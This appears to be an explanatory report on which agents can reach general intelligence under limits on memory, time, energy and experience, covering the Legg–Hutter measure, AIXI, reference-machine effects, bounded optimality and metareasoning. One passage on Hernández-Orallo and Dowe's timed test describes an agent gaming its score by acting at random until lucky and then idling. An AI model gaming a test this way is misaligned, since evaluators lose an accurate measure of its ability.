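# What kinds of agents can reach a given level of general intelligence under realistic limits on space, time and energy

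## What does the question ask, and what must one know first?

In computer science and economics, an intelligent agent is a system that takes in observations, produces actions and can be judged by how well the outcome meets a goal. Much of the theory of such agents developed around an ideal decision-maker that weighs every option, foresees every consequence and needs no resources to think. Research on resource-bounded agents examines how well an agent can do when its memory, computing time, energy and experience are all limited, and which designs can still reach general intelligence, meaning the ability to do well across many different environments.

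With unlimited computing, the best agent is AIXI, an ideal that no computer can run. Its definition fits on one line, as Hutter (2012) points out in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, but is of little direct use on a finite machine. Chess shows why. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, remark that chess is trivial given infinite computing power, because one can expand every line of play to its end and work backwards. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, estimated how long this would take. He assumed about 30 legal moves per position, which gives roughly 1,000 possibilities for a move by each side, and 40 such pairs of moves in a game, for a total of 10^120 lines of play. He wrote that at one line per microsecond the first move would take more than 10^90 years, though the arithmetic gives about 10^106. Hardware has since become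 about 10^8 times faster, according to Hsu's (2025) lecture notes on *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, which is far too little to make the search practical. Shannon also considered a dictionary listing the right move for every position, which would need no search but would have around 10^43 entries.

Machines now beat every human at chess without using either method. So the interesting question is what lies between the perfect player that nobody can run and the weak but practical one.

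### A robot with a deadline

For example, a robot arm in a depot might sort parcels from a moving belt into chutes before a truck leaves at six o'clock. Once a second, the robot receives a camera picture, which is its *observation*, and then grasps, places or waits, which is its *action*. The *environment* is everything that responds to those actions, namely the belt, parcels, chutes and clock. The *goal* is to get as many parcels as possible into the right chutes before six, measured by a reward of one point per correctly sorted parcel.

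The robot's *policy* is the rule that maps its history of observations and actions to its next action. Leike and Hutter define the word this way, and their definition doesn't mention the time, memory or energy needed to compute the action. Suppose the camera took one picture a second and could tell only ten pictures apart. After one minute there would be 10^60 possible sequences of pictures, and a policy written out as a table would need a row for each. A real robot has to store a much smaller program that computes rows as the robot needs them. Two programs can implement exactly the same policy, but one may be too slow to choose an action before the truck has gone.

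A robot that only sorts parcels is not generally intelligent, however well it sorts them. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes systems that execute a policy fixed in advance from systems that generate a course of action at run time, given a goal and the available tools. A general agent moved from a parcel depot to a hospital pharmacy would need something like the second ability. How general it looks will also depend on how much computing it gets. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues formally that average performance over a set of tasks changes with the resource budget, so "this system is general" has no stable meaning until someone states the budget.

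### The resources, one by one

Authors classify resources differently. As summarized in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026), the economist Roy Radner counted observation, computation, memory, communication and delay. This report groups resources under four headings.

*Space* covers the length of the agent's program and the working memory it uses while running. Shannon's dictionary needs too much space, nearly all of it for the program. His exhaustive search needs only about a page of code and modest working memory, but it would take too long to run.

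*Time* also covers two things, the number of computing steps and how many of them the agent can complete before the world changes. The second depends on the world as much as on the chip. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives an example of an "anytime" algorithm, which always has an answer ready and improves it if left running. The answer gets better in jumps, while the loss from waiting grows steadily. In this example, the agent does best to think for about 2.5 time units and then act. If it thinks for more than 4.3 units, it does worse than if it had acted on its first guess.

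An agent uses *energy* to carry out steps and to store information. Physics sets a minimum on how much it needs, and a battery-powered robot may run out of charge well before its deadline.

*Observations* are the experience an agent needs before it acts well. We list them separately because a faster chip does not make parcels arrive any sooner.

To some extent one resource can stand in for another. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, gives a clean case, which fits the depot if a label is smudged so that 20 bits of the address code are unreadable. A robot that tries every completion against the shipping database may need 2^20 tests, a little over a million. Each bit that someone supplies halves the work, so ten bits of hint leave 1,024 tests. (That is the rate for this particular procedure; a cleverer one might do better.)

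The exchange rate is not always so steady. Another of Sunehag's examples is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1. In each round, every cell adds its right-hand neighbour's value to its own and becomes 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. Finding one cell's value after 1,024 rounds by plain simulation takes 524,800 updates. But because 1,024 is a power of two, the intermediate terms cancel, and the answer depends only on whether the sum of two starting cells, 1,024 places apart, is odd. A program of a few lines can therefore replace half a million updates with one pass along the row, without storing any past results.

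Work done in advance can also reduce the work needed later. Suppose an untrained system solves a problem on 10% of attempts and a trained one on 40%. To have at least a 90% chance of solving it, the untrained system needs 22 independent attempts and the trained one needs five.

### Programs and how their costs grow

Counting bits and steps requires a fixed machine to count them on. The usual choice is the *Turing machine*, described by Alan Turing in 1936. A head moves along an endless tape one square at a time, reads the symbol there, and follows a finite table that determines what to write, which way to move and which internal state to enter next. A Turing machine can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can read a description of any other Turing machine from the tape and imitate it. Such a description is called a program.

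The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A very short program can output a million zeros, but a million coin flips almost always need a program of about a million bits, because they have no pattern. Switching to another universal machine changes this length by at most a constant. The measure ignores running time. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page and determine whether each endgame position is won, drawn or lost, so the complete table of endgame results has low complexity. Producing that table still takes an enormous amount of computation, as Sunehag stresses.

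For time, the distinction that matters most is between polynomial and exponential growth. Running time is *polynomial* if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as n^3, and *exponential* if each added item multiplies it. Say the robot must choose which of n parcels to load. A method that examines every group of three takes on the order of n^3 steps. A method that examines every possible selection takes 2^n. At a billion steps a second:

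| Parcels (n) | n^3 steps | 2^n steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 microseconds | 1 millisecond |
| 60 | 0.2 milliseconds | 37 years |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

Buying more computers hardly helps with the right-hand column. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the "effective compute" available to AI grows about tenfold a year through better chips, more spending and better algorithms. Even if all of that counted as raw speed, a year's growth would let the try-everything method handle only about three more parcels, while the n^3 method could handle twice as many as before. This is why theorists use "polynomial" as a rough stand-in for "feasible". There are exceptions in both directions, since an n^50 method is polynomial but too slow to use, and a problem that takes exponential time in its worst cases may be easy in the cases that turn up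 in practice.

### Acting without knowing the environment

An agent's *prior* is the set of weights it gives to the possible environments before it has observed anything. Suppose the depot sends either 90% of its parcels north or only half, and the robot gives the two possibilities equal weight. After five northbound parcels in a row, the probability of the 90% hypothesis rises to about 95%. If the robot had started with odds of a thousand to one against that hypothesis, it would have needed 17 in a row to reach the same probability. A good prior therefore lets an agent learn from fewer observations than a bad one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of a teenager learning to drive, who does not have to hit a utility pole thousands of times to learn that it is solid, having already learned this in childhood.

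Theorists also need a model of the environment simple enough to prove things about. The most common is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. The depot is an MDP if the state includes every parcel's position and destination, the arm's position and the time left, because how the parcels got there is then irrelevant. An agent that knows an MDP completely can find the best plan in time polynomial in the number of states, but a hundred parcels with two possible positions each already make 2^100 states. Planning gets much harder when part of the state is hidden, such as a label on the underside of a box. Leike and Hutter cite results that planning with hidden states is in general undecidable, meaning that no program solves every case.

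*Regret* is the reward an agent loses, compared with the best policy, because it had to learn. If the best policy would have sorted 950 of the first 1,000 parcels correctly and the robot sorted 900 while learning, its regret is 50. Theorists usually want to know how regret grows. If it levels off, the robot's early mistakes have less and less effect on its average performance, but if it keeps rising in proportion to the number of parcels, the robot is not catching up with the best policy.

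### Simon's starting point

The idea that we should judge a decision-maker relative to its own limits comes from economics. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) objected to "economic man", who computes the best of all available actions, arguing that there was no evidence that people do this when a choice is really complex. He wanted a kind of rationality compatible with the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have. He wrote that part of what we call the environment may lie "within the skin of the biological organism". For example, an animal's options are limited by how fast it can move and how fast it can think.

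Simon's main proposal was to stop searching at the first option that is good enough, a strategy he later named satisficing. In his example, someone selling a house sets an acceptable price of $15,000 and takes the first offer that reaches it. He tried a similar procedure on two chess positions by looking only for lines that led to a clearly won game. Eight moves by each side allow about 10^24 continuations, but he had to examine fewer than 100. He admitted that the procedure works only if enough of the won positions can be recognised as won.

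The statistician Leonard Savage found the same problem in probability theory. The theory requires someone betting on a remote digit of π to calculate the digit first, even when the calculation costs more than the prize. Savage suspected that any attempt to make the theory account for the effort of thinking would lead to paradox, though he could not prove it. His worry is understandable, because an agent already uses time when it considers whether to think more. Bounded optimality, a later idea, avoids this problem by evaluating the whole program running on its machine, rather than each decision.

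Simon's successors disagree about how to treat bounded agents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many economists treat them as maximisers with a few more constraints. Simon cared about the procedure, including how the search runs and what stops it. Formal work on limited agents mostly follows the economists' approach because it yields theorems. But how well a procedure works depends on the environment. A bird that picks insects off leaves does well where plants hold many insects and few insects fly, and would do badly where the reverse is true.

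### Three readings of the question

"Which agents are possible?" can mean at least three things, and a design may pass on one reading and fail on another.

The question may be about what physics permits. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) treats finite memory, finite processing speed and a finite channel to the world as hard limits on any agent. These limits are looser than one might expect. Shannon's chess dictionary, which lists the best move for every position, would need less than a millionth of the atoms in the Earth if each atom stored one bit. Its size alone would not break any law of nature, though building it would be wildly impractical.

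A computer scientist is more likely to ask what any algorithm can do within a given number of steps. Two games that look alike can differ greatly in how many steps perfect play takes. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, Shannon notes that a perfect player need only write the pile sizes in binary and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose to a perfect opponent. Otherwise, that player can win. Chess has no known shortcut like this, and Shannon doubted that one would ever be found.

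On the remaining reading, the question is what evolution or training can find. Even if a table fits inside a planet, some process must produce its 10^43 entries, and a few lines of code that save half a million steps must first be discovered. Sunehag defines *acquisition depth* as the least work needed to get from a given starting point to a system with the required ability, excluding the work of using the ability afterwards. It depends heavily on the starting point, since adapting a trained language model can take far less work than building one from nothing.

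A working brain or AI system shows that its own level of ability is possible under all three readings, because it is a physical object, it runs some procedure, and some process produced it. The work that process took is an upper bound on the work required from the same starting point with the same outside help. Lower bounds are much harder to establish, because they have to cover every possible algorithm or course of training, including those nobody has tried.

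## How is a level of general intelligence measured?

Comparing an agent that uses few resources with one that uses many requires a scale that covers both. Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed an absolute scale in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, summarized them as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and defined each part of that phrase mathematically. IQ is unsuitable because it ranks a person relative to other people, and there is no comparable population of machines.

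### The Legg–Hutter measure

The score of an agent with policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(μ, π)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. This set contains all computable environments, meaning those that a program could simulate. Chance events are allowed if a program can compute their probabilities. V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ over an endless run, and E admits only environments in which this total never exceeds 1. Legg and Hutter preferred this limit to the usual practice of discounting later rewards. A discount of 5% per step makes an agent plan only about 20 steps ahead, and some tasks need a longer view. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment in bits, relative to one fixed universal Turing machine, the *reference machine*.

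Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a description ten bits longer counts for about a thousandth as much. The weights cannot all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. A complex environment can still be easy, for instance if it has intricate rules but gives full reward whatever the agent does.

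Suppose there were only three environments. In each, the agent presses a left or right button twice and earns 0.5 for each correct press. In environment A left is always correct, in B right is always correct, and in C the correct sequence is left, then right. Let their complexities be 2, 3 and 4 bits, which gives weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. (Real environments would take many more bits.) One agent presses left, then repeats the press if it earned a reward and switches if it did not. It earns 1 in A, 0.5 in B and 0.5 in C, so its score is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/32 = 11/32. Random pressing earns 0.5 on average in every environment and scores 7/32. An agent that always presses left and then right is perfect in C but scores only 8/32.

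Specialists also score low on the full measure. Legg and Hutter argue that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude program that records how much reward has followed each action after each observation, and usually takes the best action, would score higher. An agent can also score higher by looking further ahead. In one of their examples, an agent in a playground can rest at the bottom of a slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Over two steps, climbing yields about five times as much reward, but an agent that considers only the next reward will stay at the bottom unless it climbs by chance. Legg and Hutter did not know where a human would come on the scale, but thought it might be not far above some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised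 for human senses.

### Why AIXI comes first

AIXI starts with the same weights, 2^−K for each environment. After each observation, it multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that the environment would produce that observation. It then works through every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

With only the three button environments, AIXI would press left first, because left is correct in A and C, which have more combined weight than B. If the press earned a reward, B would be ruled out and A would be four times as probable as C, so AIXI would press left again. If it earned nothing, only B would remain, and AIXI would press right. This is the agent that scored 11/32. It loses half the reward in C, but no agent that has to discover its environment can get a higher weighted total.

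If each environment μ is weighted by 2^−K(μ), the reward that a policy π can expect before its first action is the sum of 2^−K(μ) × V(μ, π), which is Υ(π). Hutter defined AIXI as a policy that maximises this expectation, so no policy can have a higher Υ. This is not independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent, because Legg and Hutter say they derived the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built around AIXI. The case for both the measure and AIXI therefore rests on the weights. Hutter also designed a computable version of AIXI, called AIXItl, which limits program length and running time.

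### Should the cost of thinking count?

The formula does not depend on how much computing an agent uses. Legg and Hutter defend this, calling resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". The limits are superfluous if every real agent has limited resources anyway, and wrong if someone might discover a vastly more powerful kind of computer, because it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Legg and Hutter add that we would not call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They also accept that an absurdly large look-up table would be intelligent if it scored well.

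The rat example is convincing, but the claim that limits are superfluous has a gap, because in the formula the environment doesn't change until the agent acts. A parcel robot that needed a year for each grasp would get the same score as one that needed a second, so the score need not reflect real hardware limits. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) adds that if computing resources are ignored, exhaustive search becomes an acceptable design and intelligent systems look easier to build than they are. To compare designs, it seems best to report two numbers, the level an agent reaches and the resources it uses to reach it. The rat then reaches a human's level with fewer resources, and nobody has to decide which of the two is cleverer.

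### A score that nobody can compute

No procedure can calculate Υ exactly, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which is not computable. Finding the shortest program for an object would require knowing which programs ever stop. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition of intelligence does not also have to be a test of it. For example, mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern of any kind, and then check real sequences for as many patterns as they can. If they defined randomness by a fixed list of checks, someone could build a regular sequence that passed them all.

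A practical test could run an agent on a sample of environments and replace K with something computable. One candidate is Leonid Levin's Kt, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A 20-bit program that runs for about a million steps has a Kt of about 40, so an environment that is short to describe but slow to run no longer counts as simple. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) similarly proposes using Jürgen Schmidhuber's Speed Prior, which favours environments that are quick to compute. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) develops another approximation.

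Hernández-Orallo had already used Kt to build a test in which people give the next letter in a sequence, such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m). Their results correlated closely with their IQ scores. But other researchers then showed that a fairly simple specialised program could do reasonably well on some ordinary IQ tests, so sequence puzzles alone can't establish general intelligence.

Sampling also concentrates the weight on a few simple environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe roughly estimate that the 16 or so simplest would carry about 95% of the weight, and many of the simplest give the same reward whatever the agent does. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits determine almost the whole score. An agent could therefore have a high Υ and still do badly in nearly every mathematically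 possible environment. Most of those environments have little structure that any agent could learn, so this matters less than it might seem, but small differences in Υ may still reflect performance in trivial environments.

### The choice of reference machine

The constant shift in K that comes with a new reference machine may matter little when K is in the thousands, but two bits are enough to upset the button example. Take a second machine on which C is the simplest environment, at 2 bits, and A needs 4:

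| Agent | Score on first machine | Score on second machine |
|---|---|---|
| Presses at random | 7/32 | 7/32 |
| Left, then left | 9/32 | 6/32 |
| Left, then right | 8/32 | 11/32 |
| Left, then repeat if paid or switch if not | 11/32 | 8/32 |

The fixed routine "left, then right" is now the best possible policy, and the agent that learns from its first press has dropped to second place.

Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change with the choice of reference machine, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that no such guarantee holds in general. An AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine.

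Their main construction is the *dogmatic prior*. It favors a chosen policy, such as doing nothing, by using an environment that behaves like the ordinary weighted mixture of all environments while the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever once the agent does anything else. On a suitably chosen machine, this environment gets about 99% of the weight. AIXI's expected reward for any other action is then below 0.01, so it does nothing for as long as its expected reward for doing nothing is above 0.01. Experience can't correct this, because while AIXI does nothing, the environment produces the same observations as the ordinary mixture and its weight never falls.

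The choice of machine matters less for pure prediction, where changing it adds only a constant number of errors, because a predictor sees the next symbol whether or not it guessed right. But an agent that never tries an action may never find out what reward that action would have brought.

Leike and Hutter agree with the obvious objection that such machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One could require that the new machine and the standard machine each be able to imitate the other with a short program. In the 99% example, the dogmatic machine can imitate the standard one with a program of about seven bits. Imitating the dogmatic machine on the standard one requires a description of the favoured policy, which is very short if the policy is "do nothing". So this rule may allow the dogmatic machine, and someone must still choose the standard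 machine.

The theorems show that a value of Υ is meaningless unless the machine is specified, though they do not show that ordinary programming languages give absurd rankings. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) accordingly treats the Legg–Hutter measure as one member of a family, in which any non-negative weights on environments define a measure of intelligence.

### Measures that include resources

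Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, replaced the universal weights with priors over the goals and environments that matter for the agent in question. He called the resulting score pragmatic general intelligence. His "efficient" version also normalises for the computing the agent uses. By that measure, the rat with human abilities would score higher than the human, a conclusion that Legg and Hutter rejected. If normalising means dividing the score by the computing used, an agent that scores 0.1 with one unit of computing outranks one that scores 0.9 with a hundred units, even if only the second can do anything useful. Such a ratio measures efficiency and gives little indication of whether an agent has reached a given level of intelligence.

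Hernández-Orallo and Dowe include physical time in their intelligence test. Their environments always leave the agent some way to affect its reward, and random behaviour earns zero on average. Their measure of an environment's complexity includes its longest response time. The test starts with the simplest environments and gives the agent about a microsecond to act, then allows more time as it goes on. Environments get harder after the agent succeeds and easier after it fails. The test can be stopped at any moment and still give a score, which is more reliable the longer the test has run.

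In a timed test, an agent could cheat by acting at random until it got lucky and then sitting still to protect its average. To prevent this, fewer of the agent's actions count toward its score the longer it has been idle. If an agent takes ten actions in the first six seconds of a minute and then stops, only its first action counts. Two robots with identical policies but different speeds get the same score on the Legg–Hutter measure, but the faster one can score higher on this test.

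François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that skill at a known task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its priors and experience into new skills over a stated range of tasks, allowing for how hard it is to generalise to them. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) summarises this as the speed of skill acquisition divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed. A look-up table with every answer stored in advance would score near the bottom on Chollet's measure, though it could score near the top of the Legg–Hutter scale. The quotient does not include computing time or energy, so a very slow learner could still score well if it needed few examples.

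Chollet also rejects the idea of one scale for all possible minds. People are good at finding a short round trip through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest trip, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. He takes this as evidence that human intelligence is broad but specialised. He proposes testing machines on human-like tasks that assume only innate knowledge about objects, agents, small numbers and basic geometry. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) objects to reducing intelligence to efficient learning, but accepts that such learning is a sign of it.

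Pei Wang's 1995 definition, which Legg and Hutter quote, describes intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. This excludes a perfect chess player with unlimited time, and it excludes AIXI, the agent at the top of the Legg–Hutter scale, which has unlimited computing power. Wang's definition fits the question of limited agents better than any of the numerical measures, but it is a condition rather than a scale, so it cannot be used to say that one limited agent has reached a higher level than another.

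### General over which tasks, and on what budget?

*The Relativity of AGI* turns the dependence on tasks and resources into part of the definition. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) The claim "A is generally intelligent" becomes AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), where T is a family of tasks, μ now stands for the probability of meeting each task, and Π is the way of scoring performance. The budget is

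B = (B_comp, B_mem, B_samp, B_time, B_tool)

which sets limits on computation, memory, samples of experience, elapsed time and calls to outside tools. Energy is missing, though one could add it. To qualify, an agent must meet nine conditions, including breadth, transfer between tasks and robustness to small changes.

The basic point is right, and Leike and Hutter's result supports it, since choosing a reference machine amounts to choosing how much each environment counts. Several of the paper's stronger conclusions go beyond what it proves. It shows that an agent can be general under one distribution and not under another by putting all the probability on one task the agent does well, and then on one it does badly. This leaves open whether an agent could be general under one broad, reasonable distribution and not under another.

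The paper also says that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can destroy generality, but its proof requires a change larger than the failure rate the definition allows. If the definition allows failure on 5% of tasks and an agent fails on none, moving 3% of the probability to tasks it can't do leaves it within the limit. A very small change can push an agent over the limit only if its failure rate is already close to 5%. The proof that universal robustness is impossible has a similar flaw, because it works only if the definition allows no failures.

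Another theorem is that no program can reliably decide which agents are generally intelligent. It relies on Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide any non-trivial question about what arbitrary programs compute. However, agents with strict resource limits are not arbitrary programs. With a finite list of tasks and a fixed time limit, an examiner could in principle run an agent on every task and work out its score, so the question is decidable, though answering it might take an impractical amount of computation.

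If one agent does at least as well as another on every task in a family, its average score is at least as high under any weighting of the tasks. In the button example, the agent that learns from its first press never does worse than random pressing in A, B or C, so it stays ahead on both machines. Whether it also beats the fixed routine of left then right depends on the weights. Leike and Hutter proved that when the family includes every computable environment, no policy does at least as well as another in all of them and better in some, because for any policy one can write an environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes everything else. Anyone who wants to rank agents therefore has to choose a narrower family of environments or defend a particular weighting.

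## What is the best that a fixed machine can do?

Once someone has chosen the environments and their weights, the next thing to settle is which program a given machine should run. In 1995 Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed a standard that a real machine can always meet:

l_opt = the program l in L_M with the highest V(l, M, E)

The best that a fixed machine M can do is run a *bounded-optimal* program, which is one with the highest expected utility among the programs it can run. L_M is the set of those programs, E is a set of environments with a probability for each, and V(l, M, E) is the expected utility when M runs program l. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Because this number is finite, at least one of the programs is bounded-optimal. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*,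 says he wanted a definition of intelligence that was certain to have a solution.

Speed affects the score because the environment keeps changing while the machine computes, whereas in the Legg–Hutter measure it does not change until the agent acts. A program may also do nothing while it computes its next action. Many policies that a program could eventually compute therefore cannot be carried out on M, because no program on M produces their actions on time.

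### Why rank programs and not actions?

A perfectly rational agent takes the best available action at every moment. No ordinary computer can do this in tournament chess. Exhaustive search has only "calculative rationality", as Russell and Subramanian call it. It eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it started, but perhaps 10^50 times too slowly.

The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1971 that an agent should maximise expected utility after allowing for the resources that deliberation uses. With a time limit for each move, Good's ideal chess player would examine whichever positions led it to the best move in time. Often it would look at the best move first and then stop, but a player that always knew where to look would hardly need to deliberate. Choosing which positions to examine is itself a computation, often a harder one than choosing the move.

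Bounded optimality avoids this by comparing whole programs over all the situations they may meet. The best program may sometimes waste time or choose badly, as long as no other program does better on average. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) describes someone who books the first hotel room that costs under $150, is within five miles of a conference, has three stars and offers breakfast. She passes over an excellent $100 room six miles away and ends up in a barely acceptable one. Her method may be the best available to her, though she would probably reverse this choice if she thought about it. Many theorists reply that any action produced by a rational procedure is rational. Thorstad thinks this hides a real mistake, and he seems right, but we can still use bounded optimality to choose the procedure.

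Limits on a machine can also change which behaviour is best. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Over a fixed number of rounds, players with unlimited computing power betray each other every time. Each will betray in the last round whatever happened before, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before that, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman about players that are machines with a limited number of internal states. If that number is less than exponential in the number of rounds, a nearly cooperative equilibrium exists.

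### A mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that scans the address on each letter and must send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. It has several recognition procedures, each with a running time and a quality. A procedure's quality is its chance of picking the right bin. The machine runs some of the procedures in a fixed order. When a signal indicates that the next letter is arriving, the machine uses the answer from the highest-quality procedure that has finished.

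If the deadline is known, the best program runs the single most accurate procedure that finishes in time. A single procedure is also best when there is no deadline but each second lowers the value of the answer by a fixed amount. If the deadline is uncertain, it can be worth getting a quick answer first and a better one afterwards.

Suppose there are three procedures. The quick one has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, the medium one has 0.5 and takes 5, and the slow one has 0.7 and takes 7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds. Running the quick procedure and then the medium one gives a 50% chance of having only the quick answer and a 30% chance of having the medium one, so the expected value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The medium procedure alone does equally well. If the quick procedure took only one second, the sequence would win outright:

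| Program | Quick procedure takes 2 s | Quick procedure takes 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Quick only | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Medium only | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Slow only | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Quick, then medium | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Quick, then slow | 0.21 | 0.28 |

Russell and Subramanian also simulated a sorter with 40 neural networks to choose from. They assumed that accuracy rises with running time, from 59% after one second to 83% after two and 99% after five. The best sequence of networks and the best single network both performed best at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the sequence earned about 7% more utility per second than the single network on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as the arrival times became less regular. The size of the gain depends on the assumed accuracy curve, but the result is a proof of optimality for a machine that someone could build, which perfect rationality cannot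 provide.

### Unknown deadlines and a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality depends on every detail of the machine, so saving one instruction can change which program is best. Computer scientists who study ordinary algorithms usually ignore constant factors in running time. Russell and Subramanian do something similar with *asymptotic bounded optimality*, or ABO. A program l is ABO if there are constants k and n0 such that, for every other program l′ and every level of environment complexity n above n0,

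V_min(l, kM, n) ≥ V_min(l′, M, n)

V_min is a program's lowest score across all environments of complexity n, and kM is the same machine made k times faster. The program is good enough if a speed-up by some fixed factor k lets it match any rival in sufficiently complex environments. Meeting this standard means much more if k is four than if k is a million.

They then show how to build one program that is ABO whatever the deadline. It runs a program that is ABO for a deadline of one time unit, then one for two units, then one for four, and so on, keeping the best answer so far. Suppose a rival program has an answer ready at time t. The first deadline in the series that is at least t is less than 2t. Because the deadlines double, running every program up to and including the one for that deadline takes less than 4t in total. A machine four times as fast therefore finishes them all by time t.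 If the separate programs already need speed-ups, the total speed-up is four times the largest of these.

In the three-procedure example, this method runs the quick procedure twice and then the slow one. On a machine four times as fast, the slow procedure's answer is ready after 2.75 seconds. On the original machine, the medium procedure's answer is ready after 7 seconds if the quick procedure runs first. The method's expected value on the fast machine is 0.55, compared with 0.25 for the best program on the original machine. Most of that gain comes from the hardware, since the best program designed for the fast machine and this deadline would score about 0.58. Not knowing the deadline therefore lowers the expected value by only about 0.03.

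The program still needs a way to tell when to stop, either a signal that the deadline has come or, if the loss from delay is known, a target quality at which to act. Russell and Subramanian leave aside deadlines that arrive without warning. Someone must also supply a good program for each fixed deadline, which is most of the work of building a generally intelligent agent.

### How long should an agent think?

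The mail sorter runs its procedures in an order that its designer fixed. A more flexible agent could decide case by case whether to go on thinking, which researchers call *metareasoning*. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out the basic theory in their book *Do the Right Thing* (1991). In the notation of Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, a summary of part of the book, the value of a computation S is

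value(S) = Δ(S) − TC(|S|)

where Δ(S) is the expected improvement in the action that the agent will take, and TC(|S|) is the cost of the time that S uses. The agent keeps performing the computation with the highest value until none has a positive value, and then acts.

Suppose the parcel robot estimates an 80% chance that a smudged label means chute A and a 20% chance that it means chute B. If it chooses chute A now, it earns 0.8 points on average. Another second of image processing would identify the right chute and raise this to 1. If the robot loses 0.1 points in missed parcels during that second, the processing gives a net gain of 0.1, so the robot should do it. If it loses 0.3 points, it should place the parcel now. If both readings of the label led to the same chute, any time spent on the label would be wasted, because the answer could not change the action.

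*Learning to select computations* (2017) describes the full problem as a Markov decision process inside the agent. The states are the agent's beliefs, the actions are computations, and each computation carries a penalty. Solving this process exactly is usually intractable, because the value of one computation depends on which others will follow. Russell and Wefald therefore suggested estimating each computation's value as if the agent would act immediately afterwards. This can make the agent stop too early. If only two checks together could overturn the robot's first choice, neither has any benefit by itself, so the robot does neither, even when doing both would be worthwhile. Still, *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) cites work in which agents using this shortcut planned better than agents that did no metareasoning. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*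 (2024) applies the same idea to language models, which also need more computation for some questions than for others.

### Where the regress stops

Estimating the value of a computation also takes time, so an agent could first estimate whether that estimate is worth making. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* gives the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement. She can first choose a method for deciding on the amount, and before that a way of choosing methods, with no obvious last level. Some economists have tried to define and solve the limit of this infinite series of problems, but the resulting problem looks very little like any that a person with limited time could face.

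Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) argue in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that accounting for the resources used to evaluate policies typically makes an agent's optimisation problem harder. Suppose maximising the utility U takes too many resources, so the agent maximises U − C instead, where C is a penalty for the resources used to evaluate each policy. This is another unrestricted optimisation problem, and C doesn't include the resources needed to solve it.

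Bounded optimality stops the regress because the comparison between programs takes place outside the agent. One program may estimate the value of every computation, another may do so only for difficult cases, and a third may never do so. Each program's score depends on how well it performs on the machine, with the time it spends on metareasoning included. The best program doesn't have to calculate that it is the best or justify how much metareasoning it does. A designer still has to decide how long to look for a good program, but the definition of bounded optimality doesn't depend on that decision.

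### Putting a price on information

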